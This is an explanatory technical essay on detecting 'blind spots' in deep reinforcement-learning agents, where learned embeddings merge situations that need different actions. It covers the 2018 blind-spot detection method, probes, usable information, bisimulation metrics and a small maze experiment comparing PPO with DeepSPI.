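# Finding the blind spots of deep reinforcement-learning agents whose states are learned embeddings

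## The first blind-spot method and its hand-written features

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. A blind spot is a situation in which the agent acts badly because its internal state does not distinguish that situation from another that calls for a different action. The agent can still fail there after learning everything its training could teach.

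*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the problem using the example of a self-driving car. The car learns in a simulator, a computer model of the road where mistakes do no harm. The simulator covers driving, turning and stopping but contains no ambulances or fire trucks. When the car later meets an ambulance on a real road, it keeps driving with full confidence instead of pulling over. In the longer journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the agent represents an ambulance and a big white car identically.

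More practice in the simulator does not fix this. A car whose state is the same for both vehicles has to respond to both in the same way, and that response is wrong for one of them. Retraining on real roads does not help unless the state changes, because a car that learned to pull over for the ambulance would also pull over for every big white car. The 2018 proposal was therefore to leave the policy unchanged, learn where the blind spots probably are, and have the car ask a person for help there.

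NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers in July 2026 that it had documented several cases of driverless cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, driving into emergency scenes, or failing to respond to flashing lights and flares. The letter gives no technical cause. Some of these cars may have had a blind spot, but a car that registers the flashing lights and still blocks the road has some other fault. Simulators have improved a good deal since 2018. Waymo (2026) describes one that generates tornadoes, flooded streets and reckless drivers as both camera images and laser-sensor depth readings. Such a simulator could supply the missing ambulance, but this helps the car only if its internal state then differs between the ambulance and the white car.

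### States, observations and embeddings

Reinforcement learning is normally formulated as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines as follows. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. The policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, where later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The action value Q(s, a) is this expected sum when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Action values measure how serious a mistake is. If the best action in a state has a value of 50, choosing one with a value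 of 49 hardly matters, but choosing one with a value of −60 is a disaster.

An agent in the real world rarely has access to the true state, meaning everything about the situation that affects which action is right. Instead, it has an observation, such as a camera image or a passage of text. In deep reinforcement learning, a part of the neural network called the encoder turns the observation, or a short history of observations, into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The policy then chooses actions based on the embedding as if it were the state. Echchahed and Castro use the example of a car in a busy city. A good embedding keeps the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians, and drops the colour of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road. Training determines which information the encoder discards.

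The agents in the 2018 experiments had a much simpler state, a list of three or five named numbers. A person had chosen which numbers to include.

### The 2018 definition

Ramakrishnan and colleagues set two worlds side by side, a simulator and a real world. The real world has features that the simulator lacks, so several true states can map to a single simulator state. An overseer (the paper's word is "oracle") has access to the true state and can judge the agent's actions. The function A(s, a) records the judgement: it equals 0 if action a is acceptable in true state s, and 1 if it is not. Write π_sim for the policy that the agent learned in the simulator. A simulator state s_sim is a blind spot if

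A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one true state s_real that maps to s_sim.

In the driving example, the simulator state "big white vehicle nearby" corresponds to two true states, one where the vehicle is a car and one where it is an ambulance. Driving on is acceptable only if it is a car, so the simulator state is a blind spot.

The definition requires only "at least one" bad case, however rare, so one ambulance among ten thousand white cars is enough. If an overseer finds the agent's own action unacceptable even once, the state is therefore a blind spot. Even after a hundred approvals, the state may still be a blind spot, because the next true state behind it could be the ambulance.

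Whether a state is a blind spot also depends on the policy and the overseer. Merging states is harmless if the agent's action suits all of them; a self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to tell red cars from blue ones. A strict overseer who accepts only the best action will find more blind spots than a lenient one who objects only to serious errors. Learned embeddings hardly ever coincide exactly, so for them the definition has to refer to regions instead of single states.

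Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in the 2020 article that two common kinds of safety alarm do not catch these errors. Novelty detectors look for inputs unlike those in training, but the agent lacks the features that would make the new case stand out. Uncertainty estimates are misleading for the same reason. An agent that cannot tell an ambulance from a white car treats it as an ordinary white car, which it has encountered thousands of times.

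### Two games with a feature missing

The experiments used two simple video games, each with two versions. The agent trained on one version, and the other represented the real world.

In Catcher, fruit falls from the top of the screen and the agent moves a paddle left or right along the bottom. The state has three features, which are the paddle's horizontal position, the fruit's horizontal position and the fruit's height. In training, the reward is larger the closer the paddle is to the point below the fruit, so the agent learns to move under every fruit. The "real" version has good and bad fruit. Fruit on the left half of the screen is always good, as in training, but fruit on the right half is bad with some fixed probability. For a bad fruit, the reward grows with the paddle's distance from the point below it, and the agent loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath. The three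 features don't include the type of fruit, so the agent cannot learn the right behaviour for both types.

The second game is a modified FlappyBird, in which a bird must fly through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe. Its five features are the heights of the two pipes and of the bird, the bird's velocity, and the horizontal distance to the pipe. The agent gets 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and earns a small bonus for flying high. In the "real" version, some pipes are steel and some are copper, but the state doesn't include the material. Copper pipes close to the ground can cause heavy wind, so the bird should approach them low, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high there.

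The method has three steps. First, an overseer gives feedback on a limited number of situations, and the method records each verdict under the simulator state the agent was in. Second, the Dawid–Skene algorithm, commonly used to reconcile conflicting answers from crowd workers, combines the verdicts on each state into one label, safe or blind spot, with a degree of confidence. Third, a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, learns to predict the label from the features. It then gives every state, including those no overseer has judged, a probability of being a blind spot. When the agent later enters a state whose probability exceeds a threshold, it takes the overseer's action instead of its own.

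The experiments used a simulated overseer instead of a person. The researchers trained a second agent on the "real" version of each game, with the missing feature supplied, and used its action values to judge actions. An action was acceptable if its value was less than a cutoff below the best action's value. The strict overseer accepted only the best action, while the lenient one accepted most actions and objected to the worst ones. This setup favors the method, because the overseer knows the true state completely and never makes mistakes. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, a follow-up by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, starts from the observation that human helpers have blind spots of their own.

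The overseer could give feedback in several ways. It could judge the agent's intended action in randomly chosen states, which is informative but not how people normally teach. It could watch the agent play and step in when an action was unacceptable (corrections). It could also play the game itself while the agent noted every action that differed from the one the agent would have taken (demonstrations). These differences are only weak evidence, because two different actions may both be acceptable. In a further variant, the overseer therefore reviewed the differences and said which of the agent's actions were unacceptable (reviewed demonstrations).

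The table gives results for the lenient overseer. F1 combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Source of feedback | Catcher: F1 on unseen states | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: steps with a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct feedback | 0.70 | – | – |
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
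| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| Agent never queries | – | −316 | 0% |
| Agent always queries | – | 12.7 | 100% |

Corrections worked best among the realistic kinds of feedback. They recovered more than half of the reward gap between an agent with no help and one with constant help, with a query on about one step in seven. But the resulting reward of −125 is still poor. Each time the bird flies high at a copper pipe, 100 points are at stake, so the agent was evidently still making that mistake, though less often.

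Demonstrations did poorly because they miss the states where the agent needs help. A competent Catcher player stays well away from bad fruit, so the demonstrations contain almost nothing about the states close to it, where an agent that chases every fruit will end up. Reviewing the demonstrations made the results worse, and the FlappyBird agent did less well than with no help at all. The overseer saw the agent's actions differ from the demonstrated ones early, while the bird was still far from trouble, and rightly marked them as acceptable. The agent therefore did not query there, flew high, and reached states for which it had no data. Corrections follow the agent's own path, but they also miss the worst states because the overseer steers the agent away first. In 2020 Ramakrishnan and colleagues addressed this by estimating how the game moves from state to state and passing each "unacceptable"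 label forward to the states that would have come next. Rewards rose in both games.

A better classifier score did not guarantee a safer agent. In the 2020 article, the researchers replaced the perfect demonstrator in Catcher with one that chose at random among acceptable actions. The accuracy of the combined labels rose from 48% to 93%, and F1 on unseen states rose from 0.26 to 0.40, but the reward fell from about 45 to −10. The algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were, which raised the threshold and reduced the share of steps with a query from 29% to 15%. With the perfect demonstrator, the agent had earned more reward despite its worse classifier because it asked for help more often than it needed to.

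### Where the list of features does the work

The method uses the hand-written list of features to decide whether two situations are the same state, to pool the labels for each state, and to generalise to states without labels.

It is easy to tell whether two states are the same when each state is three named numbers. In Catcher, two moments are the same state if the paddle position, fruit position and fruit height agree, whatever the fruit is made of. The researchers also knew exactly which true states lay behind each simulator state, because they had removed the feature themselves. By contrast, two camera images of the same street will almost never produce exactly the same embedding, and nobody has a list of what the encoder left out.

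Pooling needs several verdicts on the same state. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, a plain-language account of the work, explains why a majority vote is not enough. If the car acts correctly nine times out of ten in the situation that sometimes includes an ambulance, a majority vote labels the situation safe. Dawid–Skene instead uses all the verdicts to estimate what share of states are blind spots and how often a blind spot produces an "unacceptable" verdict. The researchers also built into the algorithm the fact that a safe state never produces an "unacceptable" verdict when the overseer judges the agent's actions directly.

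The arithmetic shows how much repetition matters. Let α be the share of states that are blind spots and q the chance that a single visit to a blind spot exposes the error. After n acceptable verdicts and no unacceptable ones, the probability that the state is a blind spot is

α(1 − q)ⁿ / [α(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − α)].

Suppose that α and q are both 0.1. One acceptable verdict lowers the probability only from 10% to about 9%. Ten lower it to under 4%, and thirty to about 0.5%. If an agent's states never repeat, n is always 1, and an acceptable verdict barely changes the probability unless some rule pools the verdicts on neighbouring states.

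Generalisation also relies on the features. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, and in Catcher a single split on the fruit's horizontal position separates the half of the screen where bad fruit can fall from the half where it cannot. The trees work well here because a person chose features that matter in the game. The individual coordinates of an embedding may not represent such useful quantities.

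Other work of the period relied just as heavily on feature lists. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) describes a system that looks for states in which human feedback is inconsistent, such as a closed door where people approve of the robot's action half the time and disapprove the other half. The algorithm then searches for a further feature that explains the split and adds it to the state. Unlike the 2018 method, it repairs the state as well as flagging it, but the missing feature must already be on a longer list that someone has written. Feedback also requires the person and the agent to share a way of referring to a situation. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that researchers generally assume a representation that people can interpret, and calls finding one "largely an open problem".

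### The assumption that blind spots leave a trace

Generalising from labelled to unlabelled states makes sense only if blind spots have something in common that the agent can detect. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explicitly assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent has, rather than occurring at random. For example, a car may have no feature for "emergency vehicle", but it may have features for size and colour, and emergency vehicles may tend to be a certain size or colour.

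Both games satisfy the assumption by construction. Bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen, and copper pipes are dangerous when they are close to the ground. The fruit's position and the pipes' height are both on the list. The experiments show that the method can exploit such a correlation, but they don't measure how often real blind spots have one. If bad fruit could fall anywhere, the random forest could still learn that standing under a fruit is risky, but it would have to call for help under every fruit.

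Even where the correlation holds, the classifier can only give a warning. It has the same features as the policy, so it cannot distinguish an ambulance from a big white car any better than the policy can. At best, it learns that big white vehicles are risky and has the car ask for help near all of them. How useful this is depends on how strong the correlation is and how disruptive each interruption is.

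An engineer can read a written list of features and judge whether the assumption is plausible. If the list includes size and colour, ambulances should leave some trace. A learned embedding has no such list, and an encoder that dropped both size and colour would leave the classifier with no information for recognising ambulances. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that continuous, high-dimensional states would require changes throughout the method. They suggested grouping similar states into clusters, or learning a smaller set of features that do not depend on visual appearance, then pooling the labels within each group and replacing the random forest with a deep neural network. They left these changes, along with tests on real people, to future work.

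## What counts as a blind spot when the state is a learned embedding

Under the 2018 definition, an agent state is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the true states that map to it. In Catcher, many true states mapped to each agent state, a list of three numbers. Usually only one true state maps to a given learned embedding, because even a slight change in the light or the camera angle alters most of the embedding's numbers.

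Applied literally, the definition then labels every error a blind spot. It no longer distinguishes a car that confuses ambulances with white cars from a car that tells them apart but hasn't learned to pull over. The first car needs a better encoder, while the second only needs more training. A definition for embeddings has to make this distinction and specify how close two embeddings must be to count as the same state.

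### Language models give each prompt its own embedding

A decoder-only Transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector at each one. It predicts the next token from the last vector, so that vector serves as the state in an agent built on a language model. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to last-token vectors is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors.

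The result requires a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. Every component of the network must be a real-analytic function of its parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness. The initial parameters must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of initial parameters.

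For any two different prompts, the researchers treat the squared distance between the embeddings as a function of the network's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, as a curve on paper has no area. The researchers construct one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different embeddings, which rules out the first case. Randomly initialized parameters therefore separate the prompts with probability one. This remains true after training, because a training step cannot concentrate the distribution of possible parameters on a set without volume. Since the number of prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs at once.

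Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the embeddings of 100,000 prompts in trained models, about five billion pairs, and found no two that matched. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in a given layer. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the vectors of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

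The theorem does not cover many image-based agents, because their encoders often use ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and is therefore not real-analytic. If two images differ only in values that ReLU sets to zero, the encoder produces exactly the same output for both. Nikolaou and colleagues leave Transformers for images as an open problem.

An agent can have blind spots even where the theorem holds, because the theorem starts from the prompt, which is only an observation. Suppose a user warns a software agent on the first page of a long conversation not to delete a certain folder, and the program later drops that page because the conversation no longer fits. The remaining text is the same as it would be without the warning, so the embedding is the same too.

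Embeddings can also differ by too little to matter. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved that noise cannot make two embeddings coincide as long as it moves each one by less than half the smallest distance between any two. Larger disturbances can. When von Strauss rounded each number in the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits, no two prompts coincided, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 coinciding pairs. (Nikolaou and colleagues found no coincidences in 4-bit models, but they rounded the network's weights and left its output unrounded.)

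The model may separate longer prompts less well, though the evidence is weak. Von Strauss found that, for the pairs the model separates least, the distance per differing token shrinks as prompts get longer. But the sampled pairs were mostly unrelated texts, which differ at nearly every position, so the number of differing tokens that the distance is divided by grows with prompt length regardless of the network. The smallest distances stayed roughly stable relative to the size of the embeddings. A more direct test would be to change one important word in a long prompt and measure how far the embedding moves.

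Finally, an embedding can contain a distinction that the policy never uses. The recovery algorithm tries candidate tokens and reruns the network until one reproduces the observed vector, but a policy only passes the embedding through a few more layers and picks an action.

### The cost of merging states exactly

A better definition can start from the simplest case, where several true states x₁, …, xₙ do share one embedding. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent is in xᵢ when it has this embedding, and let Q(xᵢ, a) be the value of action a there, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Whatever action the agent chooses, it chooses for all these states at once. Its unavoidable loss is

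min over a of Σ pᵢ [max over b of Q(xᵢ, b) − Q(xᵢ, a)].

The bracket is the value the agent gives up in xᵢ by taking a instead of the best action for that state. The sum averages this over the merged states, and the minimum selects the action with the smallest average.

Suppose a car has the same embedding for white cars and ambulances, and 1% of the white vehicles it meets are ambulances. Driving on is worth 1 on an ordinary road and −50 near an ambulance, and pulling over is worth 0 in both cases. If the car drives on, it loses 50 when the vehicle is an ambulance, an average loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If it pulls over, it loses 1 when the vehicle is an ordinary car, an average loss of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The best the car can do is therefore to drive past every ambulance, and the unavoidable loss is 0.5. Choosing at random between the two actions doesn't help, because the average loss then lies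 between 0.5 and 0.99.

Further training changes this behaviour only if ambulances become common enough. If p is the share of white vehicles that are ambulances, the expected penalty is 50p for driving on and 1 − p for pulling over. The two are equal at p = 1/51, or about 2%. Above that share, the best policy is to pull over for every white vehicle.

The loss also determines how much help is worth. Suppose the car can ask an overseer who always knows the right action, with a penalty of c per request. Asking at every white vehicle is worthwhile if c is below 0.5. A sensor or encoder that separated ambulances from white cars would also be worth 0.5 per encounter.

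Ordinary mistakes have no unavoidable loss. If the car crosses a junction at red, and stopping is the right action in every true state that maps to its embedding, stopping brings the loss to zero and more training can teach the car to stop. The formula therefore distinguishes a poor representation from unfinished training, a distinction that the 2018 definition loses.

However, the loss measures something different from acceptability. If one white vehicle in 10,000 is an ambulance, the unavoidable loss falls to 0.005, but an overseer may still refuse to let the car drive past the ambulance, and the state is still a blind spot under the 2018 definition. It is useful to keep both measures, using the 2018 definition to identify blind spots and the average loss to rank them. The probabilities pᵢ also depend on the agent's behaviour, since a car that avoids hospital districts meets fewer ambulances.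 Because Q is calculated as if the agent acts optimally afterwards, the formula understates the total loss when the agent later reaches other merged states.

### When embeddings are close but not equal

Two true states usually have slightly different learned embeddings. The policy can then respond differently to the two states, but only by as much as its output changes over the short distance between their embeddings.

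Let the two embeddings be a distance e apart. Write P₁ and P₂ for the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions at each, and A₁ and A₂ for the sets of actions that are acceptable in each state. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₂ assign to any set of actions. Suppose that moving by a distance e changes the action probabilities by at most Le in total variation, where L is a constant that describes how steeply the policy responds. Suppose also that no action is acceptable in both states. Then in at least one of them the agent errs with probability at least (1 − Le)/2. The proof takes three lines:

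1. By the limit on total variation, P₂(A₂) ≤ P₁(A₂) + Le.
2. Since A₁ and A₂ have no action in common, P₁(A₁) + P₁(A₂) ≤ 1.
3. Adding these gives P₁(A₁) + P₂(A₂) ≤ 1 + Le, so the two error probabilities sum to at least 1 − Le, and the larger one is at least half of that.

The sum in the last line is more informative than the half because it means that a low error rate in the common state forces a high one in the rare state. Suppose that Le is 0.02 and that the car drives on past a white car 97% of the time, which is an error rate of 3%. Its error rate at the ambulance must then be at least 95%. The argument gives no bound if some action is acceptable in both states. For example, slowing down may be acceptable for both vehicles, even if their embeddings are identical.

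The distance e means little without L, because multiplying an embedding by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes every distance ten times larger without changing the behaviour. A deep network's output can also change sharply after a small change in the embedding. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action switches abruptly at certain boundaries, so two embeddings on either side of a boundary get different actions however close they are. In such cases no useful L exists, and Le may exceed 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

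Measuring the change in behaviour directly is often easier. The proof uses Le only as an upper bound on the total variation between the two action distributions, so the measured value can replace it. The measurement needs a contrast pair, which is two inputs that are alike except for one distinction that matters, such as photographs of the same street with an ambulance and with a white van. If the car drives on with probability 0.97 for one image and 0.95 for the other, it has in effect treated them as the same state.

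In an embedding space, a blind spot is a region where the policy behaves almost uniformly and that behaviour is unacceptable for at least one of the true states mapped there. If two states that require different actions have identical embeddings, no policy can act correctly in both. If their embeddings are only close, retraining can make the policy's behaviour change more sharply between them, but this helps only if the distance between them exceeds the noise, meaning the variation between embeddings of the same state. For example, if two photographs of the same white van, taken a second apart, have embeddings further apart than those of the van and an ambulance, the retrained policy may just react to the noise.

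### Where the distinction is lost

A region of this kind shows that the agent fails to act on a distinction, but not why. The distinction can be lost when the true state is turned into an observation, when the observation is embedded, or when the agent chooses an action from the embedding. The right test and repair depend on which step loses it.

| Where the distinction is lost | Example | Test | Repair |
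|---|---|---|---|
| It never reaches the agent | A car with only a laser sensor cannot detect the colour of a van | Look for the distinction in the raw observations | Another sensor, or a longer memory |
| The encoder drops it | The camera image shows the markings, but the embedding does not | Compare a classifier on raw observations with a probe on embeddings | Retrain or replace the encoder |
| The policy ignores it | The embedding shows the markings, but the car drives on | Compare actions on contrast pairs, then edit the embedding and watch the action | Retrain the policy |

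The sensor example comes from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who point out that laser sensors measure three-dimensional shape but not colour, while cameras do the reverse. They suggest that one machine could therefore oversee another if its sensors measure what the other's miss.

A test of the observations must cover everything the agent receives, including earlier frames if the agent has a memory, because two true states may look alike now but have looked different ten seconds ago. If the full observations are identical, no encoder can separate the states. If the observations differ but a classifier still cannot separate the states, that is weaker evidence that no encoder could, because a better classifier or more data might succeed.

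Retraining the encoder is wasted effort when the fault lies in the sensor, because the encoder only processes what the sensor records. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about something else. If the camera missed a distinction, the embedding can contain only a guess at it, based on whatever correlates with it.

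### Probes and usable information

Researchers usually test an encoder with a probe, a small classifier trained to make a given distinction from the encoder's embeddings. To test for ambulances, they run labelled images through the frozen encoder, train the probe on some of the embeddings and measure its accuracy on the rest.

Classical information theory does not explain why the probe should be small. If a Transformer meets the conditions of the injectivity theorem, its embedding retains everything in the prompt, so by the classical measure it never loses a distinction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages. These contain complete information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decipher them, but a reader without the key learns nothing.

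Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader can use, for instance all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|X) be the smallest average error that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the true answer. Let H_V(Y) be the smallest error without access to X. The usable information is

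I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals the classical mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, and the data processing inequality no longer applies. For example, deciphering a message makes its content usable to an ordinary reader. Similarly, an encoder can turn raw pixels, from which a linear classifier can extract very little, into an embedding from which it can extract a great deal. Computation can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) formally describes how a representation that stores a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information about the label but low usable information.

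Whether something is a blind spot depends on what the policy can extract from the embedding, so the probe should match the part of the network that turns the embedding into an action. If that part is a single linear layer, the probe should be linear too. If the best linear probe cannot detect the ambulance, no linear policy on the same embedding can reliably respond to it, however long it trains. A much more powerful probe might detect it, but only through computation that the policy cannot do.

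Usable information is also easier to estimate than the classical quantity, which is hard to estimate from high-dimensional data. Xu and colleagues prove that for rule sets of limited complexity, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. They warn that a very flexible set of rules can overfit the sample and a very simple one may miss a real relationship.

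Probe scores need careful interpretation when one class is rare. If 1% of white vehicles are ambulances, a probe that always answers "not an ambulance" is right 99% of the time, and even a perfect probe gains only about 0.08 bits of usable information because there was little uncertainty to remove. With equal numbers of both vehicles, a perfect probe gains a full bit and a useless one is right half the time. The loss formula is still needed to measure how harmful a mistake is, since accuracy and usable information don't reflect that.

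The main objection to probes is that a successful probe shows only that the embedding contains the distinction in readable form, not that the policy uses it. A linear probe may pick out every ambulance from the car's embedding while the car still drives on, because its policy gives that direction in the embedding no weight. Only the actions can show whether the policy uses the distinction. If they differ on contrast pairs in the right way, the policy uses the distinction or something correlated with it. Editing the embedding so that only the probe's reading changes is a stricter test, though an edit can push the embedding into a region that no real input produces.

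Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe on a language model cannot fail because information is missing. This is true of the total information about the prompt, but a policy with limited capacity may be unable to decode some of it, and that part is effectively missing. A failed probe therefore still matters if the probe was at least as capable as the policy. Probes also need labels, so they can confirm a blind spot that somebody already suspects, such as ambulances, but cannot reveal one that nobody suspects.

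### Sameness by rewards and transitions

State abstraction shrinks a reinforcement-learning problem by treating groups of states as single states, and an older body of theory covers which groupings still let the agent find a good policy. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the many proposed grouping rules into one framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types of them.

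The strictest type is bisimulation. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), it groups two states only if every action brings the same reward and the same transitions between groups. Looser rules require only that each action has the same long-term value in both states. The loosest requires only that the same action is best in both. A good policy still exists under that rule, but the agent may fail to learn it because it averages values from states with different futures.

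Exact equality is as rare for rewards and transitions as it is for embeddings, so researchers use a graded version. Echchahed and Castro give the formula for the bisimulation metric, a distance d between states that satisfies

d(x, y) = max over a of [(1 − c)|R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + c·W(P(x, a), P(y, a))].

The first term compares the immediate rewards. In the second, P(x, a) is the distribution of next states, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The number c sets the balance between the two terms. Because d appears on both sides, an algorithm starts from a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances stop changing. Some methods then train the encoder to place states at these distances from each other. With suitable weights on the two terms, the best achievable values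 of two states differ by at most d.

If the reward includes the penalty, driving on earns 1 near a white car and −50 near an ambulance, so the bisimulation metric places the two states far apart, with a reward gap of 51. If the simulator has no penalty for blocking an ambulance, and traffic moves on in the same way after both states, the distance between them is zero, and an encoder that follows the metric perfectly will merge them. This merge is correct under bisimulation, but an overseer who knows what ambulances are for would object. Bisimulation compares states by the rewards and transitions of the task as someone specified it, and the overseer's standard can be finer than that. It can also be coarser. For example, bisimulation separates two roads that bring slightly different rewards, even if driving on is right on both.

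Whether a method separates the two states depends on which quantity it compares. The value of the best action is 1 near the white car and 0 near the ambulance, a difference of only 1, although the wrong action carries a penalty of 50. A method that compares only best values therefore has little basis for separating the states. Values under the agent's current policy can be even less informative. A cautious car that pulls over for every white vehicle earns 0 in both states, so their values are identical. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) describe how an encoder can merge two states because they have nearly the same value under the current policy, so that a later policy change applies one action to both and does serious harm in one. To prevent this, they limit how far the policy can change at each update and train the encoder to predict rewards and transitions.

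A related problem is that metric-based training can make embeddings collapse together when rewards are sparse, as Echchahed and Castro note. Early in training, almost every trajectory receives no reward, so the encoder may learn to treat states as equivalent only because the agent has not yet reached the reward that separates them.

### The 2020 suggestions applied to embeddings

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested three changes for high-dimensional states: a deep neural network as the detector, features that do not depend on visual appearance, and clusters of similar states.

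Whether a deep network helps depends on its input and on where the distinction was lost. A network that reads the embedding can learn from the overseer's verdicts to pick up information that the policy does not use. If the encoder dropped the distinction, the detector needs the raw observations. If the distinction never reached the agent, even a larger detector can only learn features that tend to correlate with it, as the random forest did. The bound on near merging also applies to the detector. If its output varies slowly across the embedding, it assigns almost the same risk to an ambulance and a white car with a nearby embedding.

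Features that ignore appearance would help a car trained in a simulator recognise a real road despite different textures and lighting. They would also make verdicts easier to pool and next states easier to predict. But an ambulance may differ from a white van mainly in its markings and lights, which such features would ignore. Someone still has to decide which visual differences are irrelevant, as they did when writing the list of features by hand. Data augmentation, which trains an agent on altered copies of its images, requires the same decision. Echchahed and Castro list colour shifts among the common alterations and add that an alteration must preserve whatever matters for the task. Shifting colours is therefore dangerous for an agent that must read a traffic light, though harmless for one that must find a door.

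Clustering states by the agent's own embedding is partly circular, because it pools the states that the agent fails to separate. An ambulance that the encoder confuses with white cars ends up in their cluster. Pooling them is correct for the final label, since one unacceptable verdict should mark the whole cluster as a blind spot, but that verdict is hard to obtain. If 1% of the images in a cluster show ambulances, an overseer who reviews images at random needs 299 reviews to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The clustering cannot direct the overseer to the ambulances, because in the embedding they look like all the other images. If the overseer reviews one typical image per cluster to save time, the method will almost certainly label this cluster safe.

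Cluster size also matters. Very small clusters contain one image each, which leaves nothing to pool. Very large ones include states that the policy treats differently, so an error in one state marks many harmless ones as blind spots. A reasonable limit, which follows from the definition above, is the range over which the action probabilities barely change. This limit makes the labels more accurate but does not make the ambulances easier to find.

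Finding these blind spots requires a measure of similarity from outside the agent. It could come from a second encoder with different training, another sensor, or written descriptions of the scenes. The search looks for pairs of states that are far apart by this measure but close together in the agent's embedding, and that receive almost the same action probabilities. An overseer can then check whether the difference matters, since many such pairs will differ only in something like the colour of a building. The search will miss any pair that the outside measure also treats as similar. For example, a second encoder may also place the ambulance next to the white car.

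## Small mazes in which agents merge places that need different actions

In a small maze, researchers know every true state and can calculate what each action is worth there. This lets them check whether an agent merges two places, and how much reward it loses as a result, without a second encoder or an overseer to search for the merge. They can also see how training produces a merge and fairly test methods meant to detect merges without labels, but experiments in such mazes cannot show how often larger agents make the same mistakes.

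### A pixel maze with two starred cells

Delgrange and colleagues built a maze with two parallel corridors. The agent starts on the left and moves right into an orange cell. When it leaves that cell, it enters the top corridor with probability 0.8 and the bottom one with probability 0.2, whatever action it takes. Each corridor has five cells, and a star marks the last one. The agent cannot go back, and every step to the right in a corridor earns 1 point, including the step out of the starred cell, which ends the episode.

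From a starred cell, the agent can also end the episode by moving up. The reward for this is n/γⁿ in the top corridor and −(2 − ε)n/(εγⁿ) in the bottom one, where n is the number of corridor cells (5), ε is the probability of the bottom corridor (0.2), and γ is the discount factor (0.99), by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. These rewards are about 5.3 points in the top corridor and −47.3 in the bottom one.

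| Action in the starred cells | Reward, top | Reward, bottom | Average return from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Up in both | 5.3 | −47.3 | −1.09 |
| Up in the top, right in the bottom | 5.3 | 1 | 8.01 |

The agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel image of the whole grid, in which the brightest cell marks its position. The image shows which corridor the agent is in, so if the embedding does not, the encoder has dropped the distinction. The encoder can give each image one of 256 codes, which is enough to give each of the maze's 16 true states its own code.

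Delgrange and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. The first was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps using the agent's most recent experience. The second was their own, DeepSPI, which adds two prediction tasks to PPO. The PPO encoder mapped the two starred cells to the same state, and the agent learned to move right in both. The DeepSPI encoder mapped them to different states, and the agent learned to move up in the top corridor and right in the bottom one. The median returns over ten runs were about 4.8 for PPO and 8 for DeepSPI.

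The PPO agent's behaviour is the best possible for an agent that merges the two cells. If it moved up in both, it would earn 0.8 × 5.3 − 0.2 × 47.3, or about −5.3 points on average, compared with 1 point for moving right. By the formula for unavoidable loss, an agent that merges the cells loses 0.8 × (5.3 − 1), or about 3.4 points, at the starred cell. Discounted to the start, this is 3.2 points, the gap between the two algorithms.

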